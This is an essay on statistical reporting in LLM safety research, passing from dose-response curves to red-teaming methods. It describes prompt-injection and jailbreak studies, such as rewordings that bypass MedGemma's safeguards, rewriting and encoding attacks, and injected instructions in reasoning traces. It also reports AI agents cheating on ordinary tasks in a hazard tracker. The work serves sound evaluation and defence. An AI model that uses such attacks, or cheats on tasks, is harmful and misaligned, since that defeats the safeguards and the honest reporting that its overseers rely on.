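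Steering experiments also show that a summary measure can change direction when none of its components does. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steered models towards refusal with eleven patterns, each at a range of strengths. With every pattern, refusals of harmful and harmless requests both rose, approaching 100%.

The test set was half harmful and half harmless, and the researchers chose it so that the unsteered model refused exactly 50% of each half. Accuracy, the share of requests that the model handles correctly, is therefore

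(harmful requests refused + 1 − harmless requests refused) / 2,

with both refusals measured as rates. It starts at 50%, and it must return to 50% once the model refuses everything. If a moderate strength produced refusals of 80% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones, accuracy would be 60%. Whenever refusals of harmful requests rise faster at first, accuracy rises and then falls, although both refusal rates only ever rise. This turn follows from arithmetic and needs no further explanation.

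Almost any bent curve can be explained by two opposing effects. That explanation counts as evidence only when someone has measured both effects, and even then they may not balance at any dose in the experiment.

### How toxicologists check a curve that turns

Curves that change direction matter in practice to toxicologists because regulators often rely on tests at high doses and work downwards to a level they consider safe. If a substance does more harm at a low dose than at a medium one, this procedure can miss the low-dose harm.

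Vandenberg, Colborn and colleagues made the best-known case for such curves in 2012, in *Hormones and Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals*. They collected hundreds of examples from cell cultures, animals and human populations, and concluded that curves that change direction are remarkably common for hormones and for chemicals that interfere with them. They also described mechanisms that would produce these curves. For instance, oestrogen makes some breast cancer cells multiply at low concentrations but is toxic to them at very high ones. Cells can also respond to a large amount of a hormone by reducing the number of receptors that detect it.

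Lorenz Rhomberg and Julie Goodman replied in the same year that the case had not been made. They objected that Vandenberg and colleagues had gathered individual examples instead of consistently weighing all the studies of each effect, including those that found nothing. A known mechanism makes a change of direction more plausible in advance, but it doesn't show that a particular experiment has found one. A long list of examples is also weak evidence of how common such curves are if the people who compiled it were looking for them.

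In 2016, Beausoleil and colleagues completed a systematic review for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). They searched for studies with signs of a change of direction and examined each apparent case with six questions:

- Could chance variation around a flat line explain it?
- Could chance variation around a monotonic curve explain it?
- Does it depend on a single dose group that may be an outlier?
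- Is the effect in one of the two directions smaller than 5%?
- Is the curve steeper than is biologically realistic?
- Does the curve change direction more than once?

An apparent change of direction passed only if the answer to every question was no. Of 179 sets of animal data, each with at least five dose groups, 10 passed, so most of the apparent turns failed fairly basic checks. Even those 10 would need replication, because an accident in one study can look like a real turn. The pass rate of about 6% is not an estimate of how many dose-response curves change direction overall, because the review concentrated on studies that already showed signs of it.

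EFSA's Scientific Committee then considered, in a 2021 opinion, whether the strongest cases made biological sense. It found changes of direction particularly relevant to effects that work through receptors, which agrees with part of Vandenberg and colleagues' argument. The committee proposed a procedure for assessing apparent changes of direction, tried it on two chemicals used in plastics, bisphenol A and DEHP, and called for internationally agreed guidance.

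The 25-run experiment fails on the first three of the six questions. A flat curve and a rising curve both fit its counts acceptably, and if the five runs at either end are removed, the remaining rates never change direction. The experiment passes on effect size and number of turns. The question about steepness can't be answered yet because nobody has established how steep such a curve can realistically be for a language model.

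### Points on both arms

AI experiments that appear to show a change of direction differ greatly in design. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) simulated groups of ten language-model agents under social pressure and varied how many were instructed to refuse harmful acts and protect others. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured how often a user's disagreement makes a model reverse a moral judgement, and varied how confident the user sounded. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Tay and Le, 2022) compared models of different sizes on tasks where larger models had seemed to do worse.

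| Experiment | Dose | Levels | Data at each level | Apparent shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukui, pilot | Share of agents with safety instructions | 11 | 2 simulations | Changes direction |
| Fukui, main study | The same | 5 | 15 simulations per language | Rises in Japanese, falls in English |
| Huang and Zhang | User's stated confidence | 3 | Up to 240 moral questions per model | Differs between models |
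| Wei and colleagues | Model size | 4 | One model, at least 300 questions per task | U on 6 of 11 tasks |

Huang and Zhang's data contain an inverted U that is hard to explain by chance. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's disagreement and measured the effect of the disagreement as the difference in reversals. The table gives this effect in percentage points for four of their models.

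| Model | Hesitant user | Fairly confident user | Certain user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 25.8 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.2 | 39.8 | 21.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.6 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

For GPT-5 mini, the rise of 14.6 points has a 95% interval from 10.4 to 18.8, and the fall of 18.8 points has one from 14.4 to 22.9. Both intervals exclude zero by a wide margin. The U for Sonnet 4.6 does not pass this test, because the interval for its second step runs from 0.0 to 5.0 and so reaches zero. In four of the nine models that responded to the user's opinion, the effect did not increase with confidence. Three of those four results remained after Huang and Zhang applied Holm's correction for multiple tests, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values.

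The GPT-5 mini result is hard to judge because the statistics are strong but there are only three doses, each with its own sentence. The hesitant user leans towards the opposite view, and the certain user declares certainty. The user in the middle also claims to have "thought about it". If the model responds to that claim, the peak comes from the wording rather than from moderate confidence. Adding the phrase to the other two sentences would test this. Testing two more levels of confidence would show whether the peak is real or comes from one unusual sentence.

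The U-shaped curves for model size have a similar weakness on one side. Wei and colleagues tested versions of Google's PaLM with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. These are the percentages of correct answers on the six tasks that they classified as U-shaped:

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation QA | 44 | 46 | 29 | 40 |
| Memo trap | 55 | 34 | 31 | 40 |
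| Modus tollens | 100 | 0 | 58 | 76 |
| Sig figs | 41 | 38 | 27 | 60 |
| Hindsight neglect | 47 | 20 | 45 | 88 |
| Resisting correction | 93 | 73 | 77 | 83 |

On three tasks (modus tollens, hindsight neglect and resisting correction), the fall depends entirely on the smallest model. Without it, accuracy rises at every step. That model was also trained on only 40 billion tokens of text, compared with 780 billion for the others. Results from other model families support the fall on many of these tasks, so it is probably real, but PaLM alone would be weak evidence for it. PaLM also has only one model at each size, so luck in training could explain some of the smaller changes, such as the rise from 29% to 40% on Negation QA.

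### The same turn in fresh data

Fukui's pilot varied the share of instructed agents from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points, with two simulations at each share, all in Japanese. The results led to four hypotheses, including that the curve would change direction and that it would have a threshold.

An experiment with eleven points and two simulations per point almost always produces a curve that changes direction. If the share of instructed agents had no effect, the eleven noisy averages would steadily rise or fall in only about one in 20 million experiments. Even a real trend would usually show several reversals with so few simulations per point.

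The main study had 15 simulations in each language at each of five shares of instructed agents, and it confirmed none of the four hypotheses. The outcome was an index that rises when agents withdraw into private thoughts or produce sexual content and falls when they make protective remarks. In Japanese, the average rose at every step, from −0.52 with no instructed agents to 1.00 with all ten instructed. In English, it fell at every step, from 1.27 to −1.22. A test for curvature was not significant in either language.

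The larger study makes a deep U unlikely but doesn't rule out a shallow one. The standard deviation between simulations was around 1.8, so a comparison of two shares had at least 80% power only for differences of about 1.8 points or more on the index. The entire rise in Japanese was smaller than that, at 1.5 points.

New data can confirm a study's main result without confirming the shape of a curve. Huang and Zhang ran a confirmation round with 80 new moral questions and new wordings for every remark, and it confirmed their main result, that the models most easily swayed by a user's opinion are not the ones most easily swayed by a bare challenge to their answer. The models also ranked in largely the same order under each remark. But models can keep the same order at each level of confidence while the shapes of their curves change. GPT-5 mini's inverted U would be confirmed only if the middle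 remark again had a clearly larger effect than the other two.

Replication also requires deciding what should stay the same. A turn caused by a property of the model should move when that property changes. If Failure-First's explanation of the right arm is correct, the rise should begin near 4,096 tokens in the original model and near 8,192 in a model with twice the context window. A U-shaped curve that turned at the same length in the second model would count against the explanation.

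### Other models and other wordings

The tasks in Wei and colleagues' study came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that entrants had to supply at least 300 examples and show the trend on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a trend specific to GPT-3 could not win. They awarded prizes to 11 of 99 submissions, and on most of the winning tasks performance declined in the majority of model families.

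That is unusually good replication, but agreement between many families of models did not justify extending the trend to larger ones. The largest PaLM model was trained with about 4.5 times as much computation as the most heavily trained model in the contest's original evaluations, and it reversed the decline on several tasks. The decline was still real within the range the organisers tested.

The number of U-shaped curves also changed as Wei and colleagues revised their paper. The first version used altered prompts and reported U-shaped curves on three of the first four winning tasks. After feedback from Ethan Perez, a contest organiser, they used the original prompts and reported two. Wei later discovered that the 62-billion-parameter model's results for two tasks had been swapped. Correcting the error made the Negation QA curve U-shaped and brought the count back to three. With only one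 model at each size, a single misplaced result was enough to create or remove a U-shape.

The prompt could also change the shape of the curve. Wei and colleagues added one worked example to each question, either a different example each time or the same one throughout. On a task where models must break an obvious pattern, accuracy with varying examples was 2.7%, 1.4%, 7.1% and 24.4% from the smallest model to the largest, which they classified as a U. With the fixed example, it was 2.8%, 0%, 0.2% and 0.2%. When the example also showed its reasoning step by step, accuracy on Negation QA climbed to 89% instead of falling and then recovering. In an earlier version of the paper, they had concluded that a scaling curve belongs to a task and prompt together, not to the task alone.

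An inverted U is just as hard to transfer from one model family to another. McKenzie and colleagues found one on a task about ignoring injected instructions, where performance improved at first and then got worse. In PaLM, performance got worse from the first step and recovered slightly at the end. The two results may still be consistent, because the early improvement may have happened below 1 billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues also received results for GPT-4 on five tasks, but they could not place the model on the curve because they did not know how much computation had gone into its training.

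The reversed slope in Fukui's main study raises the same question. In a later study of three model families in the same paper, instructed agents reduced the index in English in all three, but the increase in Japanese depended on the model, so the English result is safer to generalise.

### Changing one mechanism at a time

Wei and colleagues suggest that two competing abilities produce their U-shaped curves. Each task contains a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. In hindsight neglect, for example, the model should use the odds to judge whether a bet was worth taking, and the distractor is to judge by whether the bet won. Wei and colleagues propose that small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor, and large ones do the real task. They call this explanation speculative and note that testing the distractor alone would be an imperfect check, since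 the two tasks may interact.

Grouping questions by difficulty is another way to look for effects that an average over all questions can hide. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) did this for six data sets. As models grew, accuracy on the hardest questions tended to follow a U, while accuracy on the easiest followed an inverted U and then rose steadily.

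Each question's difficulty was its average score among the smaller models, which also form the left part of each curve. Questions that the smaller models got wrong by chance end up in the hard group, and larger models will tend to do better on them even if size makes no difference. Researchers could avoid this by using one set of models to sort the questions and another to draw the curves.

Research on thinking time comes closer to separating the effects. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two of OpenAI's reasoning models while varying how much computation the models used before answering. On tasks with clear rules, more thinking usually made attacks less successful, often bringing the success rate close to zero. In some settings, the rate rose before it fell. The researchers suggest this is because a model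 needs a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's intent.

This would be an inverted U with two opposing causes. More thinking helps the model carry out the attacker's instruction, but also helps it recognise that it should ignore the instruction. The study's tasks could be used to test this explanation. Some attacks tried to make the model answer "42" to every arithmetic problem, while others tried to make it give seven times the correct answer. Answering "42" takes almost no computation and giving seven times the correct answer takes some, so the initial rise should be stronger for the second kind of attack if the explanation is right.

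Later work has examined mainly the downward slope. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) limited open reasoning models to between 100 and 16,000 tokens of thinking. With more thinking, one model, QwQ-32B, went from correctly ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to about 75%. Extra thinking made little difference in any model on openly harmful requests, where Zaremba and colleagues had also found limited benefits. The direction depends on the kind of attack, and an average over several kinds could bend merely because one effect levels off before another begins.

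Wu and colleagues also scored the reasoning separately from the final answer. An attacker who can read the reasoning benefits from any secret or harmful passage in it, and longer reasoning is more likely to contain one, much as more attempts raise a best-of-*K* rate. In another model, R1-Qwen-14B, the share of reasoning texts free of injected content fell from about 90% to below 20% as the thinking limit increased. More thinking made final answers safer or left them unchanged, but made exposed reasoning less safe. If a leak in either place counts as a successful attack, the combined curve may change direction, and researchers can explain the change if they have both measurements.

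*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tests one of the supposed causes by changing it. Its hypothesis is that extra thinking helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. When the researchers made the underlying models more robust, for example by training them on attacks, extra thinking helped more, and differences in model size did not explain the result. Unlike an explanation fitted to one curve, this hypothesis predicted how the slope would change after an intervention.

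Longer reasoning can also make ordinary answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* describes tasks built to produce this effect, such as simple counting problems with irrelevant details, and finds that models fail in different ways. Claude models became increasingly distracted by the irrelevant details as they reasoned for longer. If a safety curve changed direction as reasoning time increased, researchers would therefore need to check whether longer reasoning had changed how the model handled the attack or had only made it lose track of the task.

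### Predictions registered in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data. It prevents researchers from passing off a later explanation as a prediction, but readers have to check what the registration covers. Fukui describes all four studies as preregistered in the abstract, but according to the methods section, the first, which tested five shares of instructed agents, was exploratory. The second was registered between an exploratory and a confirmatory stage. The other two were registered before or around data collection, and the last had documented changes to its models.

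Registering a prediction is also of little use if almost any result would fulfil it. With five doses, noise alone nearly always makes the curve change direction, so predicting only a change of direction tests very little. Zhang and colleagues took a much greater risk of being wrong by predicting a minimum improvement at one named dose.

For the U in the 25-run experiment, researchers could usefully register the prediction that the attack success rate at 2,000 tokens will be at least 20 points lower than at both zero and 15,000, in scenarios that Failure-First has not used before. They would also name the judge, the number of runs and the test for each arm. They could register a prediction about the cause too, and test it by running one model with its context window limited to 4,096 tokens and then to 8,192. At 6,000 tokens, only the smaller limit would cut out the safety instructions. If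 losing those instructions produces the right arm of the U, the attack should succeed more often under the smaller limit with the same prompt.

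## How red-teaming studies report uncertainty

Readers can check a claimed U-shaped curve only if the researchers publish the counts behind each point and explain how they collected them. Red-teaming studies, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, often leave much of this out. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, reviewed 40 papers on the safety of language models and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse attack success rates in more depth. That 10% includes measures such as precision and recall, which describe a classifier's errors but don't measure sampling noise, so even fewer papers used methods that allow for chance variation.

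Studies that do use such methods can still discard information. Machado and colleagues compared versions of a prompt with the Mann–Whitney test, which is meant for two unrelated sets of scores. Both sets came from the same 520 harmful requests, so a paired test would have suited the data better.

### Where conventions exist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to state in a checklist whether they report error bars, what variation the bars capture (such as the choice of test data or the random start of training) and how they calculated them. Authors should also make clear whether a bar shows the standard deviation of individual results or the standard error of their average, since with five results the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error. Authors may omit error bars if they give a reason, and the conference accepts that producing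 them would take too much computing.

In a 2024 paper on error bars, published by Anthropic, Miller proposes a format for tables. Each score has its standard error in brackets, and the table gives the number of questions and, if some are related, the number of clusters. Anthropic's summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls the question of whether one model beat another by luck "surprisingly understudied". To answer it, Miller wants researchers to report the difference between two models' scores with its own standard error and confidence interval, as well as the correlation between their scores on the same questions.

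The correlation is necessary because two separate error bars do not determine the uncertainty of a difference. If the standard errors of two scores are *s*₁ and *s*₂ and the correlation is ρ, the standard error of the difference is

√(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2ρ*s*₁*s*₂).

If the estimates at two doses each have a standard error of 5 points, the standard error of their difference is 7.1 points when the estimates are uncorrelated and 3.2 points when their correlation is 0.8. Error bars on a dose-response graph don't show this correlation, which a reader needs to judge the drop between two points.

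The format has the same weakness in very small samples as the textbook interval, which Bowyer and colleagues would replace with Wilson or Bayesian intervals. So there is still no single convention for calculating an interval.

Researchers also need to specify which average they are estimating. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the average over the specific questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, the average over all similar questions that the testers could have asked. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the variance between questions.

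NIST demonstrated a type of regression called a generalized linear mixed model on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gives each question its own difficulty, drawn from a common distribution. When its assumptions fit the data, it usually produces narrower intervals than simple averages do. A dose-response study could use a version such as

log-odds of success for goal *g* at dose *d* = β*d* + *u*g + *w*gd,

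where β*d* describes the overall effect of dose *d*, *u*g is how easy goal *g* is at every dose, and *w*gd is how much that dose affects this goal more or less than the others. With only five goals, the estimates of how much *u* and *w* vary would be very rough. The UK AI Security Institute offers Bayesian models of this kind in HiBayES, free software intended partly for evaluations with few data points.

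NIST has also drafted broader guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and gives 31 March 2026 as the deadline for comments. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes several of the recommendations. NIST attributes variation in a score to the random sampling of answers and the selection of test items, and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as averages. It warns that an analysis may leave out variation caused by prompt format.

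The Princeton researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to recommend reporting how much each task's results vary between runs. An AI agent that scores 70% may fail the same tasks every time or different ones each time, and the average score doesn't show which. Its developers can work on a fixed set of failures, but unpredictable ones are harder to fix or avoid.

None of this guidance deals specifically with attacks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, was written by public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results from its scope, but some of its advice still applies to attack studies. It recommends using power analysis to judge whether a test has enough items, and comparing automated verdicts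 with human ones on a representative sample.

### Small datasets and changing set-ups

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) argues that noise and inconsistent methods can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. Commonly used datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some studies use 40 or 50 of them, often without explaining how they chose them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Near a 50% success rate, two attacks tested on separate sets of 150 prompts must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, or by about 22 points with 40 prompts each.

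Large companies face the same problem when they use public data. OpenAI's 2024 work on deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules, is one of the few studies that report uncertainty, according to Beyer and colleagues. But they calculate that some of its key results would be inconclusive if based on public datasets alone.

The set-up can affect the measured success rate as much as the sample does. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B with small technical changes that a researcher might reasonably make. With the prompt format that Meta recommends, the attack succeeded on 77% of prompts. Compressing the model to save memory lowered this to 71%. Without compression, using the default prompt format of a popular software library raised it to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt lowered it to 47%. In another test, mishandling an invisible space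 character reduced the success rate by 28%.

Such differences can appear in a dose-response curve if the set-up changes between doses. Long prompts need more memory, so a team might compress the model only for the highest doses. If compression had the same effect as in this test, the results at those doses would be 6 percentage points lower for a reason unrelated to the dose. Readers could detect this only if the study described the set-up at each dose.

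Researchers use small samples partly because attacks can require a lot of computation. With its standard settings, the attack in these tests requires 256,000 forward passes through the model for each prompt, or about 38 million for 150 prompts. Beyer and colleagues accept that a small study can show that a method works, but they object that it creates extra work for later researchers, who have to rerun older methods on the same subset of prompts before they can compare results.

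### A study that reports almost everything

*Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (Buskila, 2026) is a good example of statistical reporting. The study tested 250 medical questions that the model was supposed to decline, each in its original form and in five rewordings. Each version was run three times, for a total of 4,500 runs, and the main judge gave a valid verdict on all but one.

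Buskila reports the attack success rate for each version with a Wilson interval. The rate for the original questions was 29.0% (interval 25.8% to 32.3%). Buskila also estimates how much each rewording changed the rate, with an interval from a bootstrap that resampled questions together with all their answers. The most effective rewording raised the success rate by 24.0 percentage points (interval 19.1 to 28.9).

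Before testing for significance, Buskila reduced the three verdicts on each version of a question to the majority verdict. Cochran's Q test, which extends paired comparisons to more than two conditions, showed that the six versions did not all work equally well. McNemar's test then compared each rewording with the original by counting only the questions whose majority verdict changed. For the most effective rewording, 69 questions switched from failure to success and 2 switched the other way, which gives a test statistic of

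(|69 − 2| − 1)² / (69 + 2) ≈ 61.

If switches in both directions were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Five comparisons also create five chances of a false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the five p-values and multiplies the smallest by 5, the next by 5/2, the third by 5/3 and so on. This limits the expected share of false positives among significant results, whereas Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positives at all. After the adjustment, three rewordings had a significant effect. The other two raised the success rate by 3.6 and 3.1 points, with adjusted p-values of 0.19 and 0.10.

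Buskila also had three automated judges classify every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. All three agreed on only 36.1% of answers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several judges, was 0.26. Kappa is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

so zero means that judges agree no more often than chance would produce, and one means perfect agreement. Buskila concludes that the success rates depend on the judge, while the order of the rewordings from least to most effective does not. A dose-response study could report in the same way whether each judge finds the same shape.

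Even this careful study has weaknesses. The Wilson intervals treat the 750 answers to each version as independent, although they came from 250 questions each asked three times. If the three answers to a question always agreed, the interval for the original version would run from about 24% to 35% instead of 26% to 32%. The bootstrap accounts for the repeats but treats the 250 questions as unrelated, although they came from 25 sentence templates. Using majority verdicts also changes what the tests measure. The rise is 26.8 points by majority verdict (a net 67 of 250 questions), compared with 24.0 points across the individual runs.

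The description of the two weakest rewordings as "essentially inert" also goes too far without an equivalence test.

### Average, spread or worst case

A study may give correct intervals and still report a number that doesn't answer the reader's question. Most attacks have several settings, and Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object to papers that publish the rate for only one or a few of them. They propose distributional reporting, which gives the rate for every tested setting, the average, the best rate and two further measures:

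- The variant sensitivity measure is (best rate − average rate) / best rate. It is zero if all settings work equally well and close to one if only a few work at all.
- Union coverage is the share of attack goals that at least one setting reaches.

One study tested an attack in which one model rewrites a harmful request before it is sent to another. Three rewriting instructions, each used for one, two or three rounds, gave nine settings. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best setting succeeded on 69% of 100 harmful requests, and the average across settings was 39.7%. The variant sensitivity, which is the gap between these two rates divided by the best rate, was 0.425.

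Because the number of rounds is a dose, the same data also give three different dose-response curves:

| Rounds of rewriting | Average of the three instructions | Best instruction | Goals reached with at least one instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | 48% |
| 2 | 40% | 47% | 75% |
| 3 | 59% | 69% | 88% |

The average rises almost linearly, by 20 points and then 19. Union coverage rises by 27 points and then 13, so someone who saw only that curve might conclude that more rounds would soon stop helping the attacker.

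The average estimates how often the attack works at a setting picked at random from the list, which is useful for comparing models under the same conditions. The spread shows how much a published rate depends on the setting, and so whether other researchers should expect a similar result. A company that has to defend its system against a persistent attacker needs the worst case. NIST's draft guidance, as the Princeton researchers quote it, allows high-stakes assessments to focus on best- or worst-case behaviour.

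All of these numbers depend on which settings were tested. In the rewriting attack, much of the gap between the best rate and the average comes from including settings with only one or two rounds. When every setting uses three rounds, the average is 59% and the variant sensitivity drops from 0.425 to 0.14. The worst case measured is only a lower bound, because an attacker may find a more effective setting that nobody tested.

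Union coverage also mixes the effect of different settings with the effect of more attempts. Maple and colleagues interpret the rise from 69% to 88% as a sign that different instructions succeed on different goals. But three instructions also mean three attempts at each goal. With three rounds, the instructions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of goals. If these successes were independent and all goals equally hard, at least one instruction would succeed on

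1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 ≈ 93%

of goals, which is more than the observed 88%. Running the best instruction three times on every goal would show how much of the gain comes from repetition.

In small samples, the highest observed rate tends to overstate the true rate, just as the lowest point tends to exaggerate the depth of a U. If the true success rate in the 25-run experiment were 56% at all five prompt lengths, the highest of the five observed rates would still average 81%, close to Failure-First's highest rate of 80%. Reporting only the highest rate could therefore make the model look much more vulnerable than it is at any length.

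Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, mainly publishes averages. The front page of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse, and the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks. It shows these rates without confidence intervals. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

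Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the cheating test has 25 scenarios and repeats every variant of a scenario five times. By the formula for comparing two rates, detecting the difference between two models with cheating rates of 0.8% and 1.1% with 80% power would take about 16,400 independent runs per model. That would require more than 130 variants of each scenario, so these rates alone are not enough evidence to rank the two models.

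About 124 independent runs would be enough to detect the difference between 0.8% and 8.0%, but the runs may be clustered. A model could reach 8.0% by cheating in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. In that case, the 25 scenarios would be the independent observations, and the interval would run from 2% to 25%. If the cheating were spread evenly over all scenarios, the interval could be much narrower. Publishing the rate for each scenario would let readers distinguish these cases.

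Gray Swan also lists results from public competitions, including 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people. If the attempts were independent, the 2.8% success rate would have a standard error of less than 0.01 percentage points. But only 1,179 of those people succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. An interval meant to apply to other attackers should therefore be computed by resampling people, which would make it far wider.

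### A checklist for dose-response studies

No public standard covers safety curves specifically, but researchers can combine the existing conventions with the checks that a change of direction requires. A complete report would include:

- the number of successes and runs at each dose, an interval, and whether the rate is one-shot or best-of-*K*
- the number of attack goals, how often each was repeated, and the verdict on every run
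- the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates at each dose, with the number of human labels behind them
- the dose that the model actually received, and any other change in the set-up between doses
- the planned test for each arm, how the turning point was chosen, and when the researchers fixed both
- every model, attack, dose and scoring rule they examined, including those that produced flat curves.

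The individual verdicts take little space and let other people redo the analysis. For the 25-run experiment, a file with 25 rows would be enough. Unlike the totals, it would show which scenarios changed from success to failure between zero and 500 tokens.

A second attack tested by Maple and colleagues illustrates why the number of curves matters. It disguises the harmful request in a code, and we can treat the number of examples used to teach the model this code as a dose. At one level of disguise, the success rates on Mistral-7B were 81%, 80%, 51%, 70%, 63% and 49% with 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 examples. If the 100 results at each dose are independent, the rise from 51% to 70% has a p-value of about 0.006.

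This would look like good evidence that the curve turns upwards after four examples if it were the only curve tested, but the experiment produced 18, one for each combination of three models and six levels of disguise. Multiplying the p-value by 18, known as the Bonferroni correction, raises it to about 0.11. Readers can make this correction because Maple and colleagues describe all the settings they tested.

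Failure-First's report meets part of the checklist by giving the counts, Wilson intervals and the judge's overall false-positive rate (30.8%), but it doesn't give that rate for each prompt length. The table below adds what is known about the dose received. Each row covers five scenarios, run once each, and counts full or partial compliance as a success.

| Harmless text sent (tokens) | Prompt fits the 4,096-token window | Successes | 95% interval |
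|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 4 of 5 | 38 to 96% |
| 500 | Yes | 2 of 5 | 12 to 77% |
| 2,000 | Yes | 2 of 5 | 12 to 77% |
| 8,000 | No | 2 of 5 | 12 to 77% |
| 15,000 | No | 4 of 5 | 38 to 96% |

The success rate fell by 40 points from zero to 2,000 tokens and rose by 40 from 2,000 to 15,000. The 95% interval for each change runs from 73 points in the observed direction to 16 in the other, assuming independent runs and leaving out errors by the judge. A claim that stays within this evidence could read:

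One experiment tested DeepSeek-R1 1.5B on five robot scenarios at five prompt lengths, running each combination once. A judge model rated 14 of the 25 answers as full or partial compliance, with between two and four of the five at each length. These counts fit a flat curve, a steady rise or a U, and the two longest prompts exceeded the model's context window. The experiment therefore does not establish how the amount of harmless text affects safety.
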